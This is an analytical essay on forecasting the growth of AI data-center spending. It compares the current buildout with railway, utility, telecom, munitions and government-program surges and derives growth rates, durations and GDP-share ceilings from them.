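The builders behave as if they have recognized AI's promise. Their spending was flat until 2023 and has since grown fivefold, and three of the four largest have let free cash flow turn negative rather than slow down. In October Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, and the company cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion only because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Amazon's chief executive called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Mark Zuckerberg describes Meta's goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone" (Meta, 2026).

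But companies can justify spending on this scale without believing that AI will soon do most human work. Goldman Sachs strategists estimate that the five American hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). That is a tenth of the $3 trillion a year that AI could add at Davidson's threshold. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the investment expected through 2027 makes sense if AI adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, compared with 58 points in their most extreme scenario. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentioned superintelligence when reporting its October results.

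Shareholders are less convinced by the spending than managers are. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, the worst day in the company's history, although slower growth in its search business was a large part of the reason. Amazon's fell about 7%. The totals above are corporate spending. Governments have mostly not funded the buildout, and there is no public program on the scale of Apollo.

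The evidence best fits the view that AI's promise has been only partly recognized. The companies that build data centers changed their behavior around 2024, but many of the people and institutions that could give them more money have not.

The forecast depends considerably on whether the modeler thinks AI's promise has already been recognized. If that happened in 2023 or 2024, the growth since then is the surge, and the model should start from spending of about $795 billion a year and let growth slow as chip factories reach their limits. Adding another jump later would count the surge twice.

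Davidson intended the switch to 22% growth to speed spending up. If recognition of AI's promise is still to come, the switch would instead slow spending down, because it has recently grown by about 60% a year. Only a higher rate than that would speed it up. Even 60% growth for three more years would take the five companies' spending from $795 billion to about $4.8 trillion in 2029, roughly a seventh of US GDP.

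Because AI's promise has been only partly recognized, a second wave of money could still come from governments, pension funds or more confident shareholders. TSMC would already be building as fast as it could, so much of that money would at first raise chip prices or pay for factories that take years to finish. Spending in dollars could jump again while the number of new chips grew at a rate closer to TSMC's recent 30% to 40%.

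## Which precedents resemble AI

AI companies are building with private money, as railway and telecom companies did. But a shortage of chips limits them more than a shortage of money, and in that respect they are more like wartime munitions makers. No precedent matches AI in every way that matters, so choosing a *reference class*, the past cases similar enough to forecast a new one, means deciding which similarities affect how fast spending grows.

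### Six features to compare

The growth rate of an investment surge measures different things depending on whether money, demand or production limited the surge. Spending on British railways grew as fast as investors' confidence allowed, and spending on electricity grew largely as fast as customers could use it. American munitions output grew as fast as factories could increase production. Only growth limited by production is direct evidence for a number like Davidson's 22%.

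The source of funding affects how much money is available and why the spending stops. Private investors stop when they expect losses, while a government may stop funding a wartime program because it has won the war. How long the assets last and how long they take to produce revenue determine how patient private investors have to be. A railway that lasts fifty years can earn less than expected for ten and still repay its owners, but a chip has to earn back its price in a few years.

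The size of the starting budget matters because a budget near zero can grow many times over and still be a small share of the economy. The remaining feature is whether the product can speed up its own production, and past surges offer little guidance on this. Railways carried iron for more railways, and electric motors drove the machines that made electric motors, but people still did the designing and building. If AI took over much of the work of designing chips and running chip factories, production could grow faster than past rates suggest.

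The table compares AI with five earlier surges on the other five features.

| Surge | Who paid | Main limit | Life of the assets | Revenue | Share of GDP at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1843 | Shareholders | Money | Decades | When lines opened | 1.0% |
| US electric utilities, 1900 | Utilities and their investors | Demand | Decades | As customers connected | 0.3% |
| US telecoms, 1996 | Companies and lenders | Money, then demand | Fiber decades, equipment years | Later than expected | 0.7% |
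| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Government | Materials and workers | Not a concern | None | Almost zero |
| US munitions, 1940 | Government | Production | Often short | None | Under 2% |
| AI, 2023 | Technology companies, increasingly lenders | Production | Chips years, buildings decades | Soon, but smaller than spending | 0.6% |

The last column is out of date for anyone forecasting from 2026, because AI spending has since reached about 2.5% of US GDP. Telecoms, electric utilities, the Manhattan Project and Apollo never reached that share of GDP, so they provide no evidence about how fast spending can grow from there. British railway spending passed that share around 1845, then rose 129% in one year and 46% in the next before falling.

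### Railways and telecoms

Ahamed (2026) considers the American railroad boom of the 1870s and 1880s the most instructive parallel to AI, ahead of the 1920s boom in cars, electricity and housing. Ahamed describes a pattern in which speculative money floods into a promising technology, companies build too much, and prices crash when returns disappoint.

AI companies resemble railway companies in that they have to pay for capacity before customers pay to use it, and they race to finish before their rivals. Some suppliers also finance the AI companies that buy from them, as Lucent and Nortel did for their customers in the 1990s.

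The main objection to the railroad comparison is that the largest AI builders are far richer than any railroad was. American railroads in the 1880s got only 2% of their funds from retained profits, so a scare among investors could stop construction. Amazon and Microsoft could pay for their first years of AI spending with earnings from their other businesses.

The way AI spending is funded is becoming more like the way railroads were funded. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need savings or outside money to cover the gap, as railroads did from the start.

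A second difference is that AI companies face a chip shortage, while telecom companies could buy nearly all the fiber they wanted. But the main limit on spending can change during a surge. In 1845 British railway promoters could raise almost any sum, and two years later their shareholders were struggling to pay what they had promised. A forecaster could reasonably use chip production to estimate AI's growth over the next year or two, and use railways and telecoms to judge how the surge might end.

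The railway precedents also differ from one another. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that the US government backed the American transcontinental lines with loans and land grants from the beginning, because it wanted to keep California in the Union during the Civil War. British railways and American telecoms are closer to AI in this respect.

Wang and Chen call the analogy with earlier booms "useful but dangerous", because AI has a different supply chain and makes money differently. They recommend judging each layer of the industry separately. Chipmakers have large profits and hyperscalers have strong balance sheets, while some data center developers may struggle to get power and can't be sure how long their equipment will stay useful.

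In the telecom bust, new competitors to the local phone companies cut their spending far more than wireless carriers did. A forecaster might therefore expect AI developers that depend on borrowing to cut back much more than Microsoft in a downturn. The combined spending of the five largest companies would hide some of this difference.

### How much asset life matters

In an essay that Willison (2025) excerpts, Paul Kedrosky objects to the railway comparison ("These are not railroads") because data centers are short-lived and need frequent new hardware to stay profitable. He estimated then that AI data center spending, as a share of GDP, was about 20% of the railroads' peak. The five largest companies' spending is now over 40% of that peak, so his objection matters more than it did.

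Kedrosky is right about how long the assets last. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, railroad track laid in the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s, and locomotives and railcars lasted 20 to 40 years. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing equipment wears out each year, compared with 6.5% of ordinary capital.

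The evidence for the 30% is thin, though. It comes from a study of 18,688 graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. The processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, but replacements installed in 2017 did much better. The study also measured when chips broke down, not when owners chose to replace them. Owners may retire a working chip because a newer one is cheaper to run, or keep an old one because they can't get anything better.

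The faster equipment wears out, the more a company has to spend to grow. Suppose a company owns equipment that would cost $100 billion to buy new, and prices don't change. To expand by 25% in a year, it has to buy $25 billion of additional equipment and replace whatever wears out. The table compares a railway that loses 3% of its equipment a year, which corresponds to a lifespan of about 33 years, with an owner of AI chips that loses 30%.

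| Expansion in the year | Railway's outlay ($ billion) | Chip owner's outlay ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 10% | 13 | 40 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 28 | 55 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 53 | 80 | 1.5 |

At 25% expansion, the chip owner spends 55% of its outlay on replacement and the railway spends 11%. The railway figure is realistic, since by Ulmer's estimates, replacing worn-out track and equipment accounted for about 15% of American railroad spending in 1871.

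Shorter-lived assets raise the spending needed for a given amount of capacity, though asset life makes less difference the faster a company is expanding. As long as growth is steady, asset life doesn't change the growth rate of spending. If two companies with different asset lives both keep expanding by 25% a year, spending at each also grows by 25% a year.

The difference is much larger once spending levels off. Suppose each company expands by 25% in the first year and then holds its spending constant. After five years the railway has $218 billion of equipment and is still growing by 11% a year. The chip owner has $169 billion and is growing by less than 4%, because replacement takes nearly all of its budget. Its equipment can never exceed $183 billion, because replacing 30% of that each year would take the entire $55 billion budget.

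Actual replacement costs come later than this example implies, because most of the equipment in a fast-growing fleet is new. If everything the five largest companies bought lasted exactly three years, they would have to replace their 2023 purchases in 2026, for about $150 billion, or 19% of this year's spending. In 2029 they would have to replace their 2026 purchases, for about $795 billion. If their spending had leveled off by then at 3% of US GDP, or about $1 trillion, most of it would replace old equipment rather than expand the fleet.

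Two things reduce this effect. Buildings and power equipment, which last much longer than chips, made up about 35% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure. Chips also keep improving, and if FLOP per dollar grows at Davidson's 23% a year, replacing the same computing power after three years costs about half as much. Even if spending stayed flat, the world's total computing power would still grow, eventually at about the rate chips improve.

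So Kedrosky's point is a strong reason not to use railways as evidence of what AI spending would buy once it plateaued, but only a weak reason to reject them as evidence of how fast spending can rise. After the telecom bust, companies could use their spare fiber for a decade, which helped keep their spending low. Unused AI chips would lose most of their value within a few years, so spending could recover sooner if demand returned.

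### A Manhattan Project for AI

Governments could change the comparison by taking over AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any cognitive work a person can. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that fear will begin in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and lead to such a program.

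If that happens, AI would resemble a crash program in having a rival to beat, a single goal, and a customer who cares more about speed than profit. A government can also demand first claim on scarce materials, as the bomb project did. It could also raise the limit on spending, as the American government did for defense in the Second World War, because it can tax and borrow on a scale no company can match.

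But military importance doesn't always lead to a government takeover. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises that investment will grow enormously, that this will be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. It disputes only his conclusion that a government project must follow, citing electricity, aerospace and the internet as counterexamples. In a reply, a reader defends the nuclear comparison on the grounds that making a bomb had one hard step, separating uranium, which a government could monitor and control. The reader thinks AI has a similar step and that those three industries did not.

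The reply makes government involvement more plausible, but controlling an industry is different from spending more on it. By Berg and Ho's figures, a national AI project with NASA's peak share of GDP during Apollo would spend less than a third of what five companies are spending now, so it would add to the surge without dominating it.

It also wouldn't necessarily make spending grow faster. At its present size, AI is closer to the munitions industries that were already large when the war began than to the Manhattan Project, and those industries grew far more slowly than the project did. Converting factories would also help less than it did in wartime, because high-performance chips already bring in most of TSMC's revenue. The American government couldn't simply order the conversion either, since most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan.

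A takeover would have a larger effect on how the existing chips are used. Berg and Ho expect pooling the country's chips to bring progress forward by about a year. In Davidson's model, pooling would be a jump in the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run, and total spending need not change. A modeler including a national project should therefore put most of its effect in that fraction and in the ceiling.

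In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model because it involved the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project was narrowly focused. Their argument is about how to organize the work, which also affects the spending forecast. A government that worked through existing companies, as NASA did with its contractors, might add its money to theirs. A secret national laboratory might instead replace some of the companies' spending, in which case adding its budget to their projected spending would overstate the total.

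### Electricity and "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI could transform the economy but expect this to take decades. They argue that it involves four processes, each with its own speed limits: inventing new methods, developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy.

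In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a historical analogy for AI. A firm may have to change its organization and business model before it benefits much from a new technology, and sometimes laws and norms have to change as well. According to early figures Narayanan cites, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

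Steam power and computers followed a similar pattern to electricity. An article published by the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power produced its gains only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small part of the economy. Steam required moving workers into factories, and computers required firms to change how they ran their offices.

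In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their example is models that reason at length before answering. Hardly anyone was using these models nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose automatically between its models.

The obvious problem with using this view to predict spending is that the largest companies multiplied their capital expenditure before most of their customers had worked out what to do with AI.

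Another objection is that AI might overcome the delays itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, a sufficiently capable AI could help redesign a firm, or take over a whole job without much redesign. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, sees AI's ability to improve itself as a central point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They reply that many obstacles to using powerful AI lie outside the AI, so improving its technical design won't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

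Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take self-improvement more seriously and plan to measure it regularly. They see AI improving rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Kapoor et al. still expect capabilities to improve quickly, but expect AI's effects to be limited by how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless the rules or methods for testing changed.

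These replies are more convincing about AI's effects on society than about data center construction. A company needs chips, power, permits and investors to build a data center, but it doesn't need hospitals or law firms to reorganize first. Customers' behavior matters later, when investors want to see revenue. If organizations change slowly, AI companies will have to either slow their spending or keep borrowing against revenue that hasn't arrived, as telecom companies did.

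The "normal technology" view is therefore more relevant to how long the surge lasts than to how fast it is growing now. Under this view, the buildout could be long and uneven, like that of the electric utilities, with spending pausing and then resuming as new groups of customers become ready. Suppliers can shorten the pauses by helping customers adapt. OpenAI sends engineers to work with companies such as John Deere, much as Detroit Edison once lent manufacturers motors and installed them for free.

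Some evidence so far counts against slow adoption. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the past year, which few utilities could have matched. But part of the industry's cloud revenue comes from AI developers spending investors' money, so that revenue overstates how much ordinary businesses have changed.

### Deriving spending from expected returns

A forecaster who finds none of these precedents close enough can instead estimate how much investment would be profitable. AI that can do most human work would be worth far more than a railway, and past investors never had the chance to buy anything like it. On this view, spending growth should be an output of the model rather than an input.

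Davidson's model doesn't include profit incentives. When a reader asked about this, Davidson called it a significant weakness of his report. As an example of what the model could miss, he said AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they couldn't raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many investors had recognized AI's promise.

GATE calculates investment from its returns by assuming that a planner runs the world economy for the benefit of its inhabitants. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing equipment, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. As effective compute grows, AI can automate more tasks and do more work on those it has already automated. That raises output, which leaves more to invest.

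The planner chooses the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, discounting future benefits (by default, by 5% per year). It invests a dollar in computing equipment if the extra consumption this eventually produces is worth more than a dollar of consumption today and more than the same dollar would produce in another investment. Spending therefore rises when automation is about to become more valuable, without anyone having to choose a date of recognition or a growth rate.

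Left at that, the planner would buy a colossal amount of equipment immediately. GATE prevents this with *adjustment costs*, which make equipment more expensive the faster the stock expands. If V is what the existing stock would cost at normal prices, and the planner adds a fraction x of that stock in a year, then

outlay = V × [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χa).

Here a is the time in years over which the industry can expand without serious extra cost, and χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise if it expands faster. By default, a is 2 and χ is 4. For a stock worth $100 billion, the formula gives these outlays.

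| Equipment added in a year | Value at normal prices ($ billion) | Outlay ($ billion) | Outlay ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 25 | 51 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 188 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

Replacements also count as additions, so keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the normal price when 30% of the equipment wears out each year.

The two numbers behind these costs, a period of two years and an exponent, largely determine how fast spending grows in GATE, whereas Davidson's model uses a chosen growth rate. GATE bases the two years on a study of 635 chip factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. It has no comparable evidence for the exponent, which it sets at 2 for ordinary capital and at 4 for computing equipment because the chip supply chain is harder to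 expand.

They consider values of 1 to 4 years and exponents of 3 to 5 plausible. Across those ranges, doubling a $100 billion stock in a year could cost from about $230 billion to $15.6 trillion.

Recent experience suggests that GATE's default costs are too steep, at least for the early years of a surge. If AI computing capacity is growing at 79%, as Europe 2031 forecasts, and replacement adds another 30%, the formula implies that buyers would pay about 12 times the normal price. They are clearly not paying that much more than in 2024, when the normal price was set from what Nvidia's H100 chip cost. One reason is that AI could take factory capacity from other products, which GATE doesn't model. The default may be more accurate once every additional chip needs a new factory.

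Even with such steep costs, the optimal level of AI investment in GATE is far higher than actual investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the optimum for 2025 in the default simulation was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 65 times what the five largest AI builders spent that year. The optimum is so high because workers worldwide are paid around $50 trillion a year, and AI that automated all work could capture much of that value.

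Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap between the model and actual investment. They first assumed that AI companies receive only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the model's initial figure. They then added a 50% chance, from the investors' point of view, that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes lowered the model's investment to about 15% of world output. Investors may also fear regulation or special taxes, or they may know about automation costs that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho can't say which explanation matters most.

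They take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that a model of a benevolent planner can predict what companies do. Companies compete, may lose their profits to rivals or customers, and have to raise money from people who doubt them. GATE has no interest rates or competing firms, so it can't represent bond investors refusing to lend more.

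But GATE was not meant to give exact numbers. Epoch AI describes its results as conditional on the model's assumptions rather than as forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. One of those patterns is that if investors become convinced that AI can automate most work, the returns could justify far more spending than any private precedent reached. The peak share of a past boom is therefore not a fixed limit on AI spending.

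A modeler could also adjust GATE until it reproduced actual spending. But Potlogea and Ho warn that the more bottlenecks a modeler adds to moderate the results, the more the modeler may be forcing a preferred answer. Estimating the adjustment costs from other evidence, such as past surges, would avoid some of that problem. This would require records of how much more each mile of track or ton of shells cost as production expanded faster, not just spending totals.

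## Choosing a growth rate, a duration and a ceiling

Past spending surges grew at average rates from 14% a year, for electric utilities before the First World War, to about 150%, for the Manhattan Project. A modeler can't simply take the middle of that range, because some records count dollars, others count weapons or miles of track, and a few start from almost nothing. The table compares the surges, and its last column gives the total increase from the first year to the peak, which follows from the growth rate and the duration.

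| Surge | Highest one-year growth | Average growth (instantaneous) | Ramp duration | Peak share of GDP | Fall after the peak | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1843–47 | 162% | 55% | 4 years | 7.3% | 70% in 3 years | 9-fold |
| US railroads, 1865–71 | 55% | 31% | 6 years | 5–6% | about 75% in 4 years | 6-fold |
| US railroads, 1878–82 | 80–126% | 37–45% | 3–4 years | about 4% | 66% in 4 years | 4-fold |
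| US electric utilities, 1900–12 | 36% | 14% | 12 years | 0.8% | 52% in 3 years | 5-fold |
| US electric utilities, 1919–24 | 103% | 34% | 5 years | 0.9% | 18% in 4 years | 5-fold |
| US telecom and cable, 1996–2000 | 29% | 19% | at least 4 years | 1.2% | 52% in 3 years | 2-fold |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–44 | about 600% | about 150% | 2 years | 0.4% | two-thirds in 2 years | 23-fold |
| Apollo, 1962–66 | 286% | 73% | 4 years | 0.4% | 97% in 7 years | 19-fold |
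| NASA, 1960–66 | 103% | 45% | 6 years | 0.8% | 43% in 5 years | 15-fold |
| US munitions, 1940–44 | 344% | 83% | 4 years | about 19% | 85% in 2 years (all defense) | 28-fold |
| British, German and Soviet munitions, 1940–44 | 59–86% | 26–29% | 3–4 years | – | – | 3-fold |
| AI, five companies, 2023–26 | about 100% | 56% | 3 years so far | 2.4% so far | none yet | 5-fold so far |

(The growth figures for the first American railroad boom are in miles. The munitions share divides output by a 1944 GDP of about $224 billion.)

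Every surge that averaged more than 50% growth a year peaked within four years, and AI spending has now grown 56% a year for three years. Because faster surges ended sooner, total growth varied less than annual growth rates. The six private surges before AI grew by 14% to 55% a year, but each multiplied spending by between two and nine.

Fast surges weren't always small, though. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but the fastest private surge, in British railways, was also the largest. American munitions spending grew even faster and took up almost a fifth of GDP. The fast government programs all started from a low level.

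### Forecasting from a handful of cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed what forecasters now call *reference-class forecasting* in 1979. They had noticed that people planning a project concentrate on its particulars and ignore how similar projects turned out. In their procedure, the forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, finds the spread of outcomes in that class, makes a separate estimate from the details of the new case, and then moves that estimate toward the class average:

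forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average).

Here r is the correlation between such estimates and what happened, and it normally lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the class is the three large munitions industries, which averaged 28%, and a forecaster studying chipmakers' order books expects 40%. With an r of 0.5, the forecast is 34%.

The method works best with many cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and two colleagues collected data on 258 transport projects, including 58 rail projects that cost an average of 45% more than estimated. With 58 cases, a planner can work out how much extra money would have covered the overruns on four projects in five. Six private spending surges are too few for that calculation. Nobody has a record of past spending forecasts from which to calculate r either, so r has to be a judgment.

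The fewer the earlier cases, the more likely a new one is to fall outside their range. If the new case is equally likely to land at any position in the ranking, that chance is 2 ÷ (n + 1) for n earlier cases, which is about 3% for 58 cases and 29% for six. Six also overstates the number of separate cases, because two of the surges are American railroads and two are the same electric utilities. Counting each industry in each country once leaves four cases and a 40% chance.

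There is even less evidence on growth limited by production, since all the munitions figures come from one war. A forecaster can allow for this by using a wider range than the one in the records, as Davidson did when he put 10% to 40% around his 22%.

### What to measure and which cases to keep

Before choosing precedents, the modeler has to decide what the growth rate measures. It could be spending on AI infrastructure, the number of chips made or spending on research, and each has different closest precedents.

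| Quantity in the model | Closest records | Average growth (instantaneous) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on infrastructure | Railways, electric utilities, telecoms | 14–55% |
| Number of chips made | Munitions in countries with large industries; TSMC's revenue since 2023 | 26–31% |
| Research spending | US defense and civilian research after 1950 | 15–17%, for 12 to 16 years |

A modeler who counts rising chip prices as growth in spending also has to assume slower growth in FLOP per dollar.

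A modeler estimating growth in dollar spending can drop munitions, which Goldsmith measured at constant prices, and the government programs, which had a different kind of funder. The simple average of the six remaining surges, all private, is 32%, taking the middle of the range for the second railroad boom. Averaging within each industry first, so that three railway booms don't get three times the weight of one telecom boom, gives 28%. Giving electric utilities half weight, because slow customers held them back, gives 29%.

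So the weights make little difference here, but adding the Manhattan Project as a fourth industry would raise the 28% to 59%. A modeler gains more from deciding which cases belong in the class than from fine-tuning their weights. The spread is also more informative than any of these averages. A range of 19% to 45% covers all but the slowest and fastest of the six surges.

### How much growth is left

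Those averages cover each surge from its first year to its peak. If 2023 is the starting year, AI spending is already three years into its surge, so a forecaster in late 2026 needs to know what happened in past surges after the third year.

| Surge | Third year | Further years to the peak | Average growth in those years (instantaneous) | Further increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, from 1843 | 1846 | 1 | 38% | 1.5-fold |
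| US railroads, from 1865 | 1868 | 3 | 30% | 2.5-fold |
| US railroads, from 1878 | 1881 | 0 | – | none |
| US electric utilities, from 1900 | 1904 (fourth year) | 8 | 13% | 2.8-fold |
| US electric utilities, from 1919 | 1922 | 2 | 36% | 2.1-fold |
| US telecom and cable, from 1996 | 1999 | 1 | 25% | 1.3-fold |

From this point on, none of the six surges averaged more than 38% growth a year. The median surge lasted another year and a half and grew another 1.8-fold. If AI spending did the same, it would peak at about $1.4 trillion a year, a level some forecasters expect as early as 2027. Across all six surges, the implied peak ranges from $795 billion, which would make 2026 the peak year, to about $2.3 trillion.

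These results depend on the starting years. AI's starting year is the last one before spending took off. By that rule, the British surge started in 1844 and stopped growing after its third year. Six cases also can't rule out that AI spending will follow a new pattern. But the table shows why the growth rate and duration have to come from the same case. A modeler who applied Apollo's 73% growth rate for the six years of the first American railroad boom would project an 80-fold increase in spending, about three times the biggest increase in any of these surges.

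### Years to the ceiling

If spending grows at an instantaneous rate g and GDP grows at n, spending's share of GDP grows at g − n. Setting that share equal to the ceiling and solving for time gives

years to ceiling = ln(ceiling share ÷ starting share) ÷ (g − n).

The starting share needs current figures for both spending and GDP. Spending is the roughly $795 billion that the five companies plan for 2026. Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series, shows US GDP running at $31.9 trillion a year in the first quarter, $32.6 trillion in the second and $33.0 trillion in the third. If the fourth quarter grows as fast as the third, GDP for the year will be about $32.7 trillion, and the five companies' share 2.4%. (The same spending is 2.5% of GDP on Wachter and Wachter's lower forecast for GDP.)

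A share based on the latest quarter would be higher. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest companies spent at an annual rate of $840 billion in the third quarter, and adding Oracle brings the total to about 2.7% of GDP.

GDP growth of 5% a year in money terms is a reasonable assumption. A March draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study of who is paying for data centers, used the same figure. GDP grew 5.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but using that rate would add only about three months to the slowest path to a 6% ceiling.

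The table shows the number of years from a 2.4% share to each of five ceilings.

| Ceiling (share of US GDP) | Spending grows at 22% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (analysts' consensus for 2027–29) | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4% (American railroads in 1881) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 6% (high estimate for American railroads in 1871) | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 40% (Davidson's 10% of world output) | 16.5 | 8.0 | 5.1 |

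The 2.4% is an average for 2026, so the count starts in the middle of that year. Spending would reach 6% of GDP in late 2031 at 22% annual growth, in early 2029 at 40%, and in early 2028 at 60%. Starting from the third quarter's 2.7% would shorten the time needed at 22% growth from 5.4 years to 4.7.

To reach a ceiling of 6% of GDP, spending in dollars would have to rise 2.7-fold on the fastest path and 3.3-fold on the slowest, because GDP grows more during the slower climb. Only the prewar utilities grew by that much after their third year, and they took eight more years to do it.

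### A fast phase followed by a slow one

AI spending probably needs two growth rates, because AI can take chip capacity from other products for only so long. If spending grows at g₁ for t years and at g₂ afterward, then

years to ceiling = t + [ln(ceiling share ÷ starting share) − (g₁ − n) × t] ÷ (g₂ − n).

This holds as long as spending doesn't reach the ceiling during the fast phase. The table uses 40% for the fast phase, close to several forecasts for 2027. Its last row then applies the 12% annual growth (an instantaneous rate of 11.3%) that Morgan Stanley expects for cloud companies in 2028.

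| Growth in spending | Years to 4% of GDP | Years to 6% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 22% throughout | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 40% for one year, then 22% | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 40% for two years, then 22% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 40% for one year, then 11.3% | 3.5 | 9.9 |

The slow rate matters more than the fast one when the ceiling is far away. Lowering the slow rate from 22% to 11.3% delays reaching 6% of GDP by more than five years, because spending then grows only about six percentage points faster than GDP. If the slow rate fell to 5%, spending would never reach the ceiling.

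Using a range for each input better shows what the precedents can establish. Suppose spending grows by 35% to 45% in the first year and by 15% to 30% a year afterward, with a ceiling between 4% and 7% of GDP. Spending reaches the ceiling in 1.4 years under the quickest combination and 8.7 years under the slowest. Both extremes are less likely than something in between, but reporting only "four years" hides most of the uncertainty.

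### Where to put the ceiling

A model can treat the ceiling as a peak that spending reaches before falling or as a level that spending can sustain. The evidence for the two is quite different.

To estimate AI's peak, the relevant surges are the private ones that exceeded its present 2.4% of GDP. The British railways of the 1840s and the two American railroad booms all did, peaking at between 4% and 7.3%. *Financed Like Utilities* puts the railroad boom of the 1880s near 6%, but that figure is for 1871. A figure of 20% of GDP also circulates online, but tripletao, a commenter who looked for its source, instead found a working paper with figures of 2.5% to 4.3% for various periods between the 1830s and the 1850s.

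Averages over a whole buildout are more useful for estimating a level of spending that lasts. Van Nieuwerburgh puts American railroads at 2.4% of GDP from 1865 to 1890, interstate highways at 1.6% from 1956 to 1973, electrification at 1.1% from 1905 to 1925 and telecoms at 0.8% from 1996 to 2003. AI spending has already matched the highest of these. A modeler who assumes it will stay at 4% or 6% for a decade therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on these precedents, such as the value of the work AI could automate.

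It also helps to compare a ceiling with total business investment. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts the US total, which includes offices, factories, machines and software, at an annual rate of $4.3 trillion. Six percent of GDP is now about $2 trillion, so AI investment at that ceiling would equal almost half of the total. That could happen, since British railways took half of all investment in 1847, but it would affect other industries.

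The comparison is loose because the five companies also build abroad. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of networking equipment for data centers goes to the United States, in line with where hyperscalers spend their money. Applying that percentage to all the companies' spending gives a domestic share of 1.7% rather than 2.4%. If the ceiling applies to investment inside the United States, spending that grows at 22% would take 7.4 years to reach 6%, rather than 5.4.

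### Allowing for a bust

Spending fell by at least half within four years of the peak in five of the six private surges. The exception was utilities in the 1920s, where spending held roughly steady for several years and then collapsed in the Depression. A path that rises to a ceiling and stays there should therefore be one possibility among several rather than the default.

Spending can fall even if investors were right. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies must spend heavily to build up a larger stock of equipment, but much less to maintain it afterward. If there is only the one productivity boom that current plans imply, long-run investment settles at $441 billion a year, 45% below the five companies' spending in 2026. One further boom would raise that to about $1.2 trillion a year, and two would raise it to $3.2 trillion.

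*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) derives booms and busts from a simpler model of supply, demand and investment. Investment adds to supply, and sales attract more investment but also use up demand, which takes time to recover. If investment is too strong, supply overshoots, sales drop and investment falls until demand returns. Linking several technologies together can make these cycles chaotic. Roman and Bertolotti matched the model to the pattern of trading in digital collectibles rather than to data center spending, so it supports the possibility of a bust but is little help in estimating how deep it would be or how soon it would come.

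*Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), describes a shift from cash to debt. This shift also makes a bust more likely than it was in 2024, because lenders can stop lending.

How much a bust would slow AI depends on how much spending goes to replacing old chips. If a fleet of chips grows steadily at rate g, a fraction δ wears out each year and prices don't change, replacement takes δ ÷ (g + δ) of the budget. With GATE's 30% for δ, that is 58% of spending when the fleet grows at 22% and 43% when it grows at 40%. Spending could therefore fall by 42% in the first case and 57% in the second before the number of working chips began to shrink. A fall like telecom's 52% would shrink the fleet in the first case but not the second, and a fall like the railroads' 66% to 75% would shrink it in both.

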